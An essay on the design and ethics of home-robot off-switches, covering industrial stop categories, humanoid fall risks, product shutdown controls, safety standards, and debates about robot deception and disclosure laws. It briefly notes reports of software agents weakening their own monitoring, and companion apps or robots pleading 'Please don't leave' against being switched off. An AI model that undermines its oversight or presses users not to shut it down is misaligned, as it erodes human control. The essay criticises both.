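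This is a problem for Sandry's rule that a robot should make clear that it is a machine. A maker who wants to spare people's feelings will choose the folding movement and get a robot that seems more alive. But the collapse is no better at reminding people that the arm is a machine, since most people who saw it compared the arm to something dying. Death is also the more misleading comparison, because it suggests a permanent loss when someone could switch the arm on again. Sleep correctly suggests that the arm will become active again, although it may also suggest that the arm can hear and might wake by itself.

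The folding movement has an advantage over a spoken plea because it comes after the person has pressed the switch, so it can't delay that shutdown. It might affect the next one, as might the collapse if people put off pressing a switch that seems to kill something. Oberlender and Erel tested only one shutdown per person and want to see what happens after several.

The experiment also can't show which part of the folding made the arm seem more alive. The folding was slow and controlled, it looked like sleep, and it gave the students one more skilled movement to watch just before they rated the arm. A third group could have watched the arm lower itself at the same speed, in a straight line, to a marked resting place. If those students had stayed just as calm but rated the arm as less alive, makers would know they could leave out the imitation of sleep.

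### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers already distinguish between these kinds of shutdown. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains the three stop categories in NFPA 79, an American safety standard for industrial machinery. The categories differ in what happens to the power supplied to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine).

| Stop category | What happens | On the robot arm | On a standing humanoid |
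|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately | The arm collapses | It may fall |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the actuators lose power | The arm folds, then goes off | It can sit or lie down first |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the actuators keep their power | The arm holds still | It can stand still and keep its balance |

Category 0 depends least on the machine, because removing power works even when the control software has failed. Category 1 is gentler, but it works only if the machine can still carry out the movement. Category 2 is a pause, so the machine could move again.

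According to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, an emergency stop is a safety function that a person must be able to start with a single action, usually by pressing a button. Engineers count it as a complementary measure because it doesn't keep people away from the danger. The stop category is separate, and describes how the machine stops once someone has pressed the button.

Engineers also have to decide which command takes priority when two conflict. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), motor maker Kollmorgen's summary of the international standard IEC 60204, gives stop commands priority over start commands, and category 0 stops priority over other stops. Category 0 and 1 stops must also work in every operating mode. In a home, a robot would therefore have to stop as readily in the middle of a chore as when it is waiting for orders.

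### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

A robot arm on a table can go limp without hurting anyone, unless someone's hand is under it. A humanoid needs power to stay upright because it must constantly correct its balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes balancing robots in a draft standard as machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

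A rough calculation gives an idea of the danger. Suppose that a robot of height L topples like a stiff rod while its feet stay in place. Equating the energy it loses in falling with the energy of its rotation gives the speed at which its head reaches the floor:

v = √(3gL)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.68 metres tall, v is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A real humanoid with limp knees would probably crumple and land more slowly, and soft padding would reduce the injury. But even a light humanoid weighs 25 to 30 kilograms, enough to knock over a toddler or someone unsteady on their feet.

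Four-legged robots are more stable, but they can also fall when their power is cut. Unitree Robotics' *GO1 User Manual* (2021) describes an emergency function for developers that cuts a robot dog's power, which makes it drop to the ground unless it is hanging in a protective frame. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* adds that its four-legged robot can slide, roll or fall after losing power because its legs do not lock by themselves. A robot that someone has just switched off on stairs may therefore still be dangerous.

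Many legged robots have a gentler option called damping. The motors stop holding the robot's posture but resist any movement of the joints:

τ = −bω

In this formula, ω is the speed at which a joint turns, τ is the torque the motor applies against that motion, and b sets how strongly the motor resists. The faster a knee gives way, the harder its motor resists, so the robot sinks gradually to the floor. If b is zero, the joint is limp, which robot makers call zero torque.

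AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide*, for the humanoid X2, recommends switching to damping first and then to zero torque. It advises having at least two people present so that the robot doesn't tip over, with someone holding the handle on its back or resting it against a chair. In an emergency, the operator switches straight to zero torque. One robot from UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoids, instead has a button on the remote control that stiffens all the joints. If that doesn't work in time, a button on the robot's back cuts the power.

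None of these stops is safest in every situation. Suppose a humanoid is holding a frail woman's forearm to help her out of an armchair, and something goes wrong. If the joints go limp, the robot lets go of her and may land on her. If they stiffen, it keeps supporting her, but it also keeps squeezing her arm if that was the fault. If the whole body sinks slowly, it may pull her down too. A better stop would treat parts of the body differently, relaxing the hand while the legs keep balancing, and lowering the robot only when nobody is leaning on it. A maker who can't build such a stop shouldn't sell the robot for lifting people out of chairs.

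### Two humanoids that people can buy

The Unitree R1 is 1.23 metres tall and weighs 25 to 29 kilograms, depending on the version. Its makers and sellers market it to both consumers and researchers. According to the *Unitree R1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, the emergency stop is on a handheld controller. The operator has to hold down two buttons, L2 and B, for more than five seconds. The robot then enters damping mode and gradually lowers itself to the ground.

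This is a sensible way for a balancing robot to stop, but an untrained person would find it difficult to start. A visitor would have to find the controller and know which two buttons to hold. Five seconds is also long enough for a robot moving at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, to travel seven metres if it keeps going until the command takes effect.

MYBOTSHOP tells owners that only people who know the R1 and its instructions should operate it, and says robots are dangerous when untrained people use them. That is reasonable advice about driving the robot, but a visiting grandchild may be the only other person in the room when the R1 has to stop. A family would therefore need to teach the child how to stop the robot without letting the child drive it.

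Switching the R1 off properly takes longer. The owner moves it to an open space, holds the handle behind its shoulders, puts it into a standing posture in which it can't balance by itself, and lays it on its back. They then make the joints limp with the controller and turn off the battery with a short press followed by a long one. A healthy adult can do this, but someone who uses a walking frame probably can't lay down a 29-kilogram machine. Starting it again is no easier, because a person has to hold the robot while it gets up.

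NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X, is a more ambitious product for the home. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *NEO Home Robot* at a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, as a humanoid that folds laundry, tidies shelves and talks with its owner through a built-in language model. It is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a knitted suit over soft padding. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company plans to deliver it to the first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X employees had priority for robots from the first weeks of production and tested them at home.

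Owners can control NEO by voice or through a phone app, and can steer it from anywhere with a virtual-reality headset, according to 1X's *NEO* order page. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners can end a scheduled task at any time. These controls are convenient for stopping a chore that is going badly, but they are not ideal in an emergency, because a phone may be locked or in another room, and the robot may not hear or understand a voice command over a child's screams. A buyer should ask 1X to demonstrate a way to stop the robot that needs neither a phone nor speech, and to show what the robot's body does when someone uses it.

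A second person can also control NEO. When the robot can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees through its cameras and guides its movements. According to SMARTmania, the employee can connect only at the agreed time, after the owner has approved the connection by voice or phone. Rings of light on the robot's ears then change colour (to blue, according to BGR). In one early demonstration for journalists, a person steered NEO the whole time, and it still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

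The lights help only if people know what they mean. A babysitter who has never heard of these sessions may see two blue rings and not realise that a stranger can see the kitchen. People also need to know whose command takes priority. If a son is steering NEO through his mother's flat from another city and she wants it to stop, her command should override his, even if he is the registered owner.

### Asleep but still listening

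NEO and the R1 each have four microphones. Jang and colleagues explain that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, and listens and responds only when appropriate. To do this, it has to process sound before anyone gives it a command, so its microphones must be working while it waits, even if it isn't recording or responding. An owner still has to find out whether the microphones keep working while NEO is charging or after someone has told it to sleep.

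The stop categories don't cover this, because they concern the power to the motors. A robot can lie limp on the floor while its computer and microphones are still running. The R1's emergency stop is a separate procedure from turning off the battery, so an owner who wants to be sure the R1 can't hear should turn the battery off or take it out.

Standards use more exact language than product design does. In its draft revision of the standard for service robots, ISO (2024) defines "autonomous mode" as the mode in which a robot carries out its task without direct human intervention, and gives the example of a robot waiting for a command. By that definition, a humanoid standing motionless in the corner with its head bowed isn't off if it would respond when spoken to.

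The sleeping posture is therefore riskier on a home robot than on Oberlender and Erel's arm, which had nothing to overhear. People talk more freely in front of someone who is asleep. If a robot folds up and closes its eyes while its microphones are on, the posture misleads visitors about what the robot is doing. Makers could prevent this by having a robot fold up only when its microphones and cameras have no power. A robot that is only waiting could stand upright with a light on.

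### The standards are behind the products

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, is the international safety standard for service robots, including those in homes. In June 2026, ISO listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The certification company Intertek already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so publication was probably close.

The 2024 version of the draft covers most of the subjects that matter for an off-switch. It has clauses on power failure and shutdown, stopping functions, stability control, restarting, the display of a robot's status, and protection against unauthorised use. It also has new material on cyber-security and data protection, and a clause on mental stress. The draft refers to other standards on ergonomics and on how fast parts of the body approach a machine. According to a footnote, designers should consider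 whether the figures in those standards suit the intended users, especially elderly people and children.

It does not cover robot toys, so a companion that its maker sells as a toy would come under other rules. It also deals mainly with human safety, and accidentally wiping a robot's memory normally injures nobody.

ISO is developing a separate standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. But the standard is for industrial workplaces closed to the public. ISO excludes household robots from it and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482.

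A family that buys a humanoid in 2026 therefore relies on a general standard for service robots, while the specialised work on balance concerns factories. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, reported that most existing robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable when standing still. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather also named emotional influence and untrained users, both common in homes, among the risks that standards overlook.

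The stability clauses in draft ISO 13482 may close part of this gap, since they deal with robots that become unstable while travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something. A maker can also go further than a standard requires.

### What a home off-switch has to do

An off-switch in a home has to work for people who have never read the manual. They should be able to reach it and understand it, and it should work without the robot's consent. Switching the robot off should be reversible, and users should be told what is lost when they do it. A six-year-old and an 85-year-old man with a walking frame are good test users, because a control that suits a trained adult can fail both.

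The six-year-old can't reach a button on the back of a tall robot, and the man can't reach it if he has fallen and the robot is standing over him. Pressing it also means walking up to a robot that is already behaving dangerously. A handheld controller avoids this, but only for whoever is holding it. A home therefore needs several ways to stop the robot, such as a large button on its front, another on the wall, and a third that the man wears round his neck. One firm press should be enough, since arthritic fingers may not be able to hold down two small buttons for five seconds.

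Children will press such a button for fun, which is a reason to make stopping safe rather than to lock the button. If the robot responds by standing still or sitting down, the family loses a minute to a prank. If it responds by falling, the maker has to keep the button away from children, who may then be unable to stop the robot when they need to. Anyone in the house should be able to stop the robot, but it makes sense to require a code or an adult's key to restart it.

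People also have to understand what the control will do. Many participants in the German experiment needed more than one attempt to switch Nao off. A label such as "Stop: robot will sit down" would help the 85-year-old understand what is about to happen and where not to stand, whereas "damping mode" would not. An adult can show the child the shutdown on the first day and explain that the robot folds up so that it doesn't fall over. Because few people can learn a procedure during an emergency, it would also help to practise the shutdown every week.

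The stop must work even when the robot's software would keep the robot moving. A robot holding a pan of hot water can say so while it is stopping, but the command shouldn't pass through the conversational language model, which could misinterpret it or respond with an objection. Developers have reported software agents weakening their own monitoring, which is another reason to keep the stop separate from the program it controls. The stop also shouldn't need an internet connection, or it could fail during an outage or after the maker has closed its service.

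This requirement conflicts with the need for a gentle stop. Only working software can lower a humanoid to the floor, and the software may be what has gone wrong. A time limit might solve this. When someone presses the button, a simple separate circuit starts counting, and the robot has perhaps two seconds to get down safely. If it hasn't, the circuit cuts the power to the motors and the robot falls. The maker would have to find the right limit for each robot by testing. In the man's home, even a rare fall could be serious, so a robot on a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power might be a better choice than one on two legs.

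If the man knows that he can undo a mistaken stop, he has no reason to wait until he is certain that something is wrong before pressing the button. The iCat's users had a reason to wait, because they expected that switching it off would erase it. Erasure should therefore have its own control, well away from the stop button, with a delay and a warning. The robot should also save its memory continuously, because a frightened person can't be expected to follow a slower shutdown procedure. Fourier warns that forcing its GR1 humanoid to shut down by holding the power switch for 15 seconds may corrupt files.

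The robot's body has to be recoverable as well as its memory. If the R1 sinks to the floor in the only doorway between the bedroom and the bathroom, the 85-year-old won't be able to lift it and may try to climb over it. A home robot should be able to get up without anyone holding it, or be light enough to drag aside with its joints limp. If a robot meets neither condition, its maker should at least have it stop out of the way when there is time to choose where.

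Finally, people should know what they lose by switching the robot off and what stays on. A small display could read "Motors off, microphones off, memory saved", as long as each part is based on a measurement, such as whether the microphones have power. If the memory isn't safe, the display should show this before an ordinary shutdown. In an emergency, the robot should stop first, and the explanation can come later. The six-year-old needs a shorter explanation. A parent can say that the robot is off, can't hear them, and will remember the child tomorrow, but only if this is true.

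For the 85-year-old, the most important loss may be the robot's ability to call for help, rather than its memory. If his daughter relies on the robot to call her when he falls, switching it off at night also switches off the alarm, and neither of them may realize this until he falls. Before an ordinary shutdown, the robot should tell him that it won't be able to call for help and send his daughter the same message. He may still want it off, because it has cameras and he is getting undressed. A separate wrist alarm would let him switch the robot off and still get help if he falls.

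## Rules that require machines to say what they are

A well-designed off-switch protects people from being physically harmed by a robot, but it does less for someone who leaves the robot on because they think it would be lonely switched off. Some rules therefore address what people believe about a machine, usually by requiring its maker to disclose that it is a machine.

### The British Principles of Robotics

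In September 2010, two British research councils invited experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to a retreat on robots. The group wrote five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and in print in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots, unlike the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which robots are supposed to obey.

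The drafters wrote every rule in both semi-legal language and a version for the public, and the two versions of Rule 4, on deception, differ. In the semi-legal version, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The public version only forbids using the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit such users. If a robot seal comforts a woman who believes it is alive, and nobody profits from her mistake, the seal complies with the public version even though its machine nature is not transparent to her.

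Boden and colleagues thought robot toys could comfort people who can't look after a pet. They worried, though, that once someone was attached to such a toy, its manufacturer could claim that it had needs or desires and charge the owner for meeting them. They accepted that a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence, but wanted owners to have a guaranteed way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot is and perhaps what its maker built it to do. They suggested bar codes on robots, or a public register that a parent could search. They mention off-switches only under the rule about obeying the law, as one way for designers to protect people's privacy and control over their own lives.

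Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, describes the politics behind the rules, which she helped to write. Officials feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted the media to focus more on safety and less on frightening predictions. The participants themselves raised the issue of deception. All of them had seen people become confused about what robots are, and they worried that companies and governments would exploit this confusion. Bryson gives the example of an owner who overinvests in a robot by hiring a house sitter to keep it from being lonely.

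The drafters agreed more about the danger than about how to prevent it. They found rule 4 the hardest to word, and Bryson knew of no author who was entirely happy with the final text. Other roboticists objected that some robots have to deceive to work, since a companion robot may relieve depression only if it makes its user feel less alone. Bryson replies that experiments could test this. She doubts that emotional involvement requires deception, because people get involved with fictional characters and with objects that plainly can't think. Another objection was that the rule denies that robots could ever be more than ordinary machines. She answers that if an AI changed what a machine can be, its maker could comply by telling people about the change.

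One drafter, the philosopher Tom Sorell, later had doubts about applying the rule. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, point out that designers of care robots may also want to support users' autonomy, or capacity to live by their own choices, which could include choosing to enjoy an illusion. According to Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sorell and Draper consider a robot's design deceptive only if it intentionally makes people believe that the robot is a real human or animal. By that standard, the robot seal Paro isn't deceptive, because it can comfort people who know that it isn't a seal.

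Sharkey and Sharkey think this bar is too high, because people can be deceived when nobody meant to deceive them. The viceroy butterfly has the markings of the inedible monarch, so birds avoid it, though the butterfly doesn't intend to deceive them. Similarly, someone who believes that a robot loves them has been deceived, even if its designers only wanted to entertain. Sharkey and Sharkey's definition is more useful for preventing harm, since the user's mistake has the same effects whatever the designers intended. Intention matters more when deciding whom to blame, but a company may still be at fault for a mistake it should have foreseen.

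The Principles never became law, but BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, incorporated them in 2016. The standard lists deception and anthropomorphism as hazards. *Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) describes a 2016 workshop that reviewed the Principles. The participants argued over whether robots are ever more than tools, but all agreed that the Principles needed amending.

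### The argument that robot companionship depends on a false belief

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a stronger case against robot companions some years earlier. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, was responding to suggestions that robots like Sony's Aibo could keep lonely older people company. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extended the argument to robots in aged care. It runs roughly as follows:

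1. The main benefit of a robot companion is that its owner feels loved or cared for.
2. The robot doesn't love or care for anyone.
3. So the owner gets this benefit only by believing, consciously or not, something false about the robot.
4. People want to be loved and cared for, and not merely to believe that they are.
5. So the robot makes its owner happier without making the owner's life better, and it is wrong to build robots for this purpose.

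Sparrow and Sparrow support the fourth step with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experiences you like. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, because they want to have friends and not just the experience of having them. Sparrow also thinks people have a duty to see the world accurately, although he calls it weak.

Comparing social robots to Nozick's machine is a little unfair, because someone can stroke a robot seal for half an hour and still telephone her sister, whereas entering the machine means giving up everything else. But the comparison does apply to a care home that uses the seal to replace people. Sparrow and Sparrow expect care homes to do this because staff make up 75 to 80% of the operating costs of high-care homes in Australia.

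The third step is the easiest to attack. Sparrow and Sparrow concede in a footnote that people might enjoy a robot without any delusion, but they compare this to having an interesting view out of the window, and don't expect it to improve anyone's life much, or for long. So the dispute is about how much a person can benefit from a robot while knowing what it is.

Sparrow and Sparrow also see a problem with the off-switch. Friends and pets make demands based on their own needs, often at inconvenient times, and Sparrow and Sparrow think this is part of what makes these relationships rewarding. Designers imitate these demands by building robots that sulk when their owners neglect them. But a selling point of a robot pet is that its owner can turn it off when they are busy or bored. A robot with an off-switch is unlikely to have the independent presence that a relationship needs, but removing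 the switch would eliminate most of the robot's advantage over a dog.

This is a serious objection to selling a robot as a friend, but it matters less for the kind of partnership Sandry describes. A bomb-disposal team can work with a robot that has no wishes, as long as it has abilities of its own.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose a fair way to settle the matter for aged care: ask older people. A representative group of them would hear from robot makers and their critics over an extended period, then vote on options that include human care. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that the group would reject most of the proposed robots. This test requires disclosure, because people cannot give an informed opinion about a robot without knowing what it is.

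### Turkle's fear that people will settle for less

In a 2017 article quoted by Sharkey and Sharkey, Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies how people relate to technology, writes that robot companions for children offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". A robot always listens and never needs anything back, and Turkle fears that children who get used to this may not develop empathy. Disclosure wouldn't remove this worry, because a child or an adult could get used to such a companion while knowing that it is a machine.

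There is little direct evidence for this. Sharkey and Sharkey share the worry but call the risks speculative, because no ethics committee would let researchers raise children with only robots for company. They cite Romanian orphans who grew up with hardly any human contact, and the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments on baby monkeys left with mothers made of wire or cloth. These cases show how much harm severe deprivation does, but not what happens to a child who has family and friends as well as a robot.

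### Robots as characters

Many people seem to enjoy robots without being fooled. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares a social robot to a magic show, where the audience helps to create an illusion while knowing it is one. Clark and Fischer (2023) argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat a robot as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet or an actor in a play.

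On their account, someone looking at a depiction can think about three things. With Aibo, the first is the machine, which has a battery and a power switch on the back of its neck. The second is the machine seen as a representation of a dog, which includes the wagging tail but not the switch. The third is the character, the dog that the owner imagines. These are connected part by part, so when the tail moves, the imagined dog wags its tail, and when the battery runs out, the imagined dog stops doing anything. People switch between the three quickly. In Denmark, a woman answered "Cheers" when an armless drinks-serving robot proposed a toast, then leaned over and talked to her companions in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

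The theory explains how people can have real feelings about a character without holding false beliefs. In a study that Clark and Fischer cite, 150 women watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother grieves for her daughter, and about a fifth of them cried. They presumably knew that the actress had not lost a daughter. Aibo's owners wrote on an online forum that they cared about the robot or saw it as family, yet 75% of their posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". If Clark and Fischer are right, the third step of Sparrow's argument fails for people like these.

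It also gives a sensible account of switching a robot off. A puppeteer who takes his hand out of Kermit the Frog ends the performance without harming Kermit. Likewise, someone who switches off Aibo stops the machine that was depicting a dog. They can enjoy playing with the dog, and even say goodnight to it, without wondering whether switching it off hurts it.

Clark and Fischer also think their account explains why some people won't play along with social robots. In the Seattle experiment, 97% of the children returned Robovie's greeting and shook its hand. When the Danish drinks robot greeted people in a concert hall, 78% responded. In a laboratory, only 40% returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting. If social responses to machines were automatic, as the media equation implies, such large differences would be surprising. People may be deciding whether to join in, although the robots, places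 and people also differed between the studies.

Some commentators on the article objected that people who are actually interacting with robots treat them as real social agents, or that robots form a category of their own in people's minds. The experiments with Nao give some support to this. Clark and Fischer note that nobody in the audience at *Hamlet* runs onstage to save Polonius, because people who follow a play know that their help isn't needed. But some of the Germans who left Nao on did so because it had said it was scared, which looks rather like running onstage. A defender could answer that leaving a robot on took no sacrifice, so these participants may just have been playing along. Their refusal would be stronger evidence if leaving the robot on had been expensive or dangerous.

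The comparison with fiction also has a limit, which Clark and Fischer acknowledge. The characters that robots depict can do real things. If Honda's humanoid Asimo kicks a ball to you, the ball really moves. If a robot depicts a friend who wants to hear about your day, a real microphone picks up what you say and a real company stores the recording, even if the friend is fictional.

The most valuable part of Clark and Fischer's theory may be what they call authorities, the people responsible for a depiction. When a ventriloquist's dummy insults somebody, everyone can see who is responsible, but a robot's authorities are out of sight. Clark and Fischer also discuss *The Wizard of Oz*, in which Dorothy finds a man behind a screen working a giant head. The drafters of rule 4 aptly borrowed the same story, but making a robot's "machine nature" transparent would be like showing Dorothy only that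 the head is a prop. A user who hears a robot ask for a paid upgrade already knows that it is a machine, and it would help more to know who wrote the request and who gets the money.

### Young children and people with dementia

A person can knowingly pretend that a robot is a character only if they can distinguish the character from the machine. Clark and Fischer summarise research on when children learn to do this. Two-year-olds use dolls as pretend characters, but children are about four before they understand how television represents physical objects, and at least seven before they distinguish fictional worlds as adults do. Clark and Fischer leave open what children of each age understand about robots.

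They do have an explanation for why most of the older children in Seattle said that Robovie had feelings but few objected to selling it. "Robovie" can mean the machine or the character, so a child could be saying that the character has feelings and that the machine is for sale. This explanation fits badly with the younger children who said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the robot dinosaur Pleo. Most of the children in Seattle also didn't believe that somebody was controlling Robovie, so they had not identified the authority behind it.

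Even a child who knows she is only pretending that a toy is alive may need protection. Telling secrets to an ordinary teddy bear is harmless because the bear isn't connected to the internet. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that a child who confides in a connected toy may not realise that its maker could use the information to sell things. A child wouldn't learn this from a notice that the toy is a machine, and parents need to know it before they buy the toy.

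The reply to Sparrow is weakest for people with dementia. Some care homes give residents baby dolls, which can bring back memories of being a parent and give them something to talk about. According to research that Sharkey and Sharkey cite, many residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are willing to give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. Nobody designed the dolls to deceive them. Robot pets can cause the same confusion, and a dead battery makes it worse. In AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh reports that when some robot pets ran out of power, people thought the pets had died.

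Clark and Fischer write that when a robot stops moving, people have to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. These patients concluded something much worse than either, so for them a still robot isn't a useful reminder that it is a machine. Staff should keep the robot charged, and if they have to switch it off, it would be kinder to do so out of sight.

Whether to give vulnerable people a robot such as Paro at all is a harder question. Sparrow argues that the comfort it brings rests on a delusion and is therefore not a real benefit. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) again puts objective elements of welfare ahead of happiness, and Sætra (2020) also questions whether making patients happier is enough reason to use the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. They accept that Paro can improve the well-being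 of vulnerable people, but fear that relatives who see someone content with a robot will visit less.

Their approach seems better for a frightened patient who will forget the explanation in ten minutes, because it is hard to see what she would gain from the truth. But a relative or carer then has to understand the robot on her behalf. They should know what it does, what it records and who profits from it, and should check whether people are visiting her less. The public version of rule 4 fits her case better than the semi-legal one, because staff can refrain from exploiting her even when they can't make the robot's nature clear to her.

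Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots and deceit* discusses how a care robot should respond when an older person asks when their long-dead parents are coming to visit. "They'll be here soon" is false, and the truth may feel like losing them again. The robot could instead ask what the parents were like, which comforts the person without saying anything false, though it would be safer for the robot to call a member of staff.

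Sharkey and Sharkey would forbid robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people unless the maker had shown convincing evidence that the robots improve well-being, much as drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it.

### Disclosure rules in Europe, California and China

Governments have since written disclosure rules, mainly with chatbots in mind. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has covered systems that interact directly with people. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like answers in natural language and can meet a user's social needs. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The details below come from that draft,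 and the final text may differ.

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | California: SB 243 | China: draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must disclose | That the person is interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | That the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human; to users it knows are minors, in every case | That the user is interacting with AI and not with a person |
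| When and how often | By the first interaction at the latest; no repeats | No set interval for adults; for known minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, with a suggestion to take a break | At first use, at each new login and when a user seems too dependent; a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use |
| Physical robots | Covered if they contain an AI system that interacts with people | Not named, but a talking robot that keeps up a relationship seems to fit the definition | Not named, but a robot that imitates a person and interacts emotionally seems to fit |
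| Leaving or switching off | No such right in this article | No such right | Emotional companion services must be easy to leave and must not obstruct users who want to go |

The European exception for obvious cases probably exempts many robots. Under Article 50, the test is what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person, who could see that a plastic robot on wheels is not human. Under the recitals, which explain how to read the Act, companies should also consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if a system is meant for them. The maker of a robot for dementia patients therefore can't assume that patients will recognize it as a machine just because visitors would.

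Article 50 also deals with people mistaking a machine for a person, which robot owners rarely do. The owner of a furry robot that squeaks may think that it is unhappy, but the article does not require anyone to correct that. Another part of the Act is closer to the British rule 4. It bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also requires a stop button or a similar control, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk, and a companion robot is not in this class just because it talks.

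California's law takes more account of long relationships, but its timing suits an app better than a robot. The reminder comes after three continuous hours, so a child who talks to a robot for 40 minutes before school and an hour in the evening may never hear it. The law exempts some voice-controlled speakers if they don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke emotional responses. A robot like Moxie, which remembered earlier conversations with a child, would have had trouble qualifying for this exemption. Robots that communicate only by squeaks and movements appear to fall outside the law, although people get attached to them too.

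Of the three, only the Chinese draft has a rule about leaving. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button or saying certain words, a companion service has to stop promptly. The "Please don't leave" messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would be hard to reconcile with this rule, as would a home robot that begged its owner not to switch it off. The draft also expects companies to handle the withdrawal of a service properly, for example by announcing it in advance, which would have helped the families who had Moxie robots. It bars services from imitating an older user's relatives.

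All three sets of rules suit phones and computers better than robots in shared homes. A phone usually has one user, who sees the notice. A robot may be set up by a son who accepts the terms, but used by his mother, who lives with it and has poor eyesight, and by a grandchild who visits on Sundays. If the robot stays logged in for a year, a notice shown at each login won't appear again after the first day. The robot could say the notice aloud when it meets someone new, but it would then have to recognise who is new, which raises privacy problems.

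### Do reminders work?

A reminder could change what people believe about a robot, how attached they are to it, or how well they live with it, and the evidence differs for each.

Beliefs about robots can change, at least for a short time. The best evidence from a physical robot is the Dutch experiment in which an adult's repeated explanations made Nao seem much less alive to children, who still felt almost as close to it. Nobody tested the children again a month later. A standard notice that "this is an AI" contains far less information than the adult's specific explanations, so it may have less effect.

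Attachment seems harder to change. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has suggested a law that would make robots continually remind users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would stop people getting attached. Their doubt is supported by the Aibo forum, where members kept mentioning batteries and computers while calling the robot family. Bomb-disposal operators also got attached to robots they knew were machines. If attachment doesn't depend on a false belief, reminders won't prevent it, and makers have less reason to fear that honesty will drive customers away.

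Too little is known about how long-term contact with social robots affects well-being. Van Maris and Caleb-Solly took part in a long-term study of whether a robot that expressed artificial emotions would deceive healthy older adults or make them attached to it. The researchers concluded that there seem to be no adequate tools for determining the ethical impact of such contact. Legislators who require a reminder every two or three hours are therefore mostly guessing at the right interval.

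Reminders might even do harm. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that constant reminders could spoil the comfort some people get from a therapeutic robot pet. Lonely people may be harmed most. According to research cited by Sharkey and Sharkey, people who lack social contact are more likely to anthropomorphise, so a reminder contradicts more of what they feel. A widower who tells his robot that he doesn't want to go on living might hear in reply that it is only a machine and cannot care about him. The reply is true, but he may take it as one more rejection, when he needs the robot to put him in touch with a person.

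The opposite danger is that he goes on confiding in the robot and never tells anyone else. That is a good reason to remind him of what it can't do, though preferably not while he is in distress. An explanation could come on the first day and again when he asks what the robot is or when it asks him for money. At the nightly shutdown, the robot could also tell him that it is going off, that it won't hear him until morning, and whom he can call.

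Results from chatbots can't settle whether a spoken reminder that a robot is a machine would work. De Freitas's participants knew they were talking to software and still stayed for another message, but they had only just started talking to it. Having to charge a robot reminds its owner that it is a machine, which could make a spoken reminder unnecessary. But the robot's body also makes it seem present in the room, which could make the reminder more necessary.

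A useful trial would give similar home robots to several hundred people for six months. Some would hear nothing after the first day, some would hear a standard notice every few hours, and some would get specific explanations at shutdown. The researchers would ask owners what they believed about the robot and how lonely they felt, and would count how often the owners saw other people. They would also ask everyone to switch the robot off at an inconvenient moment.
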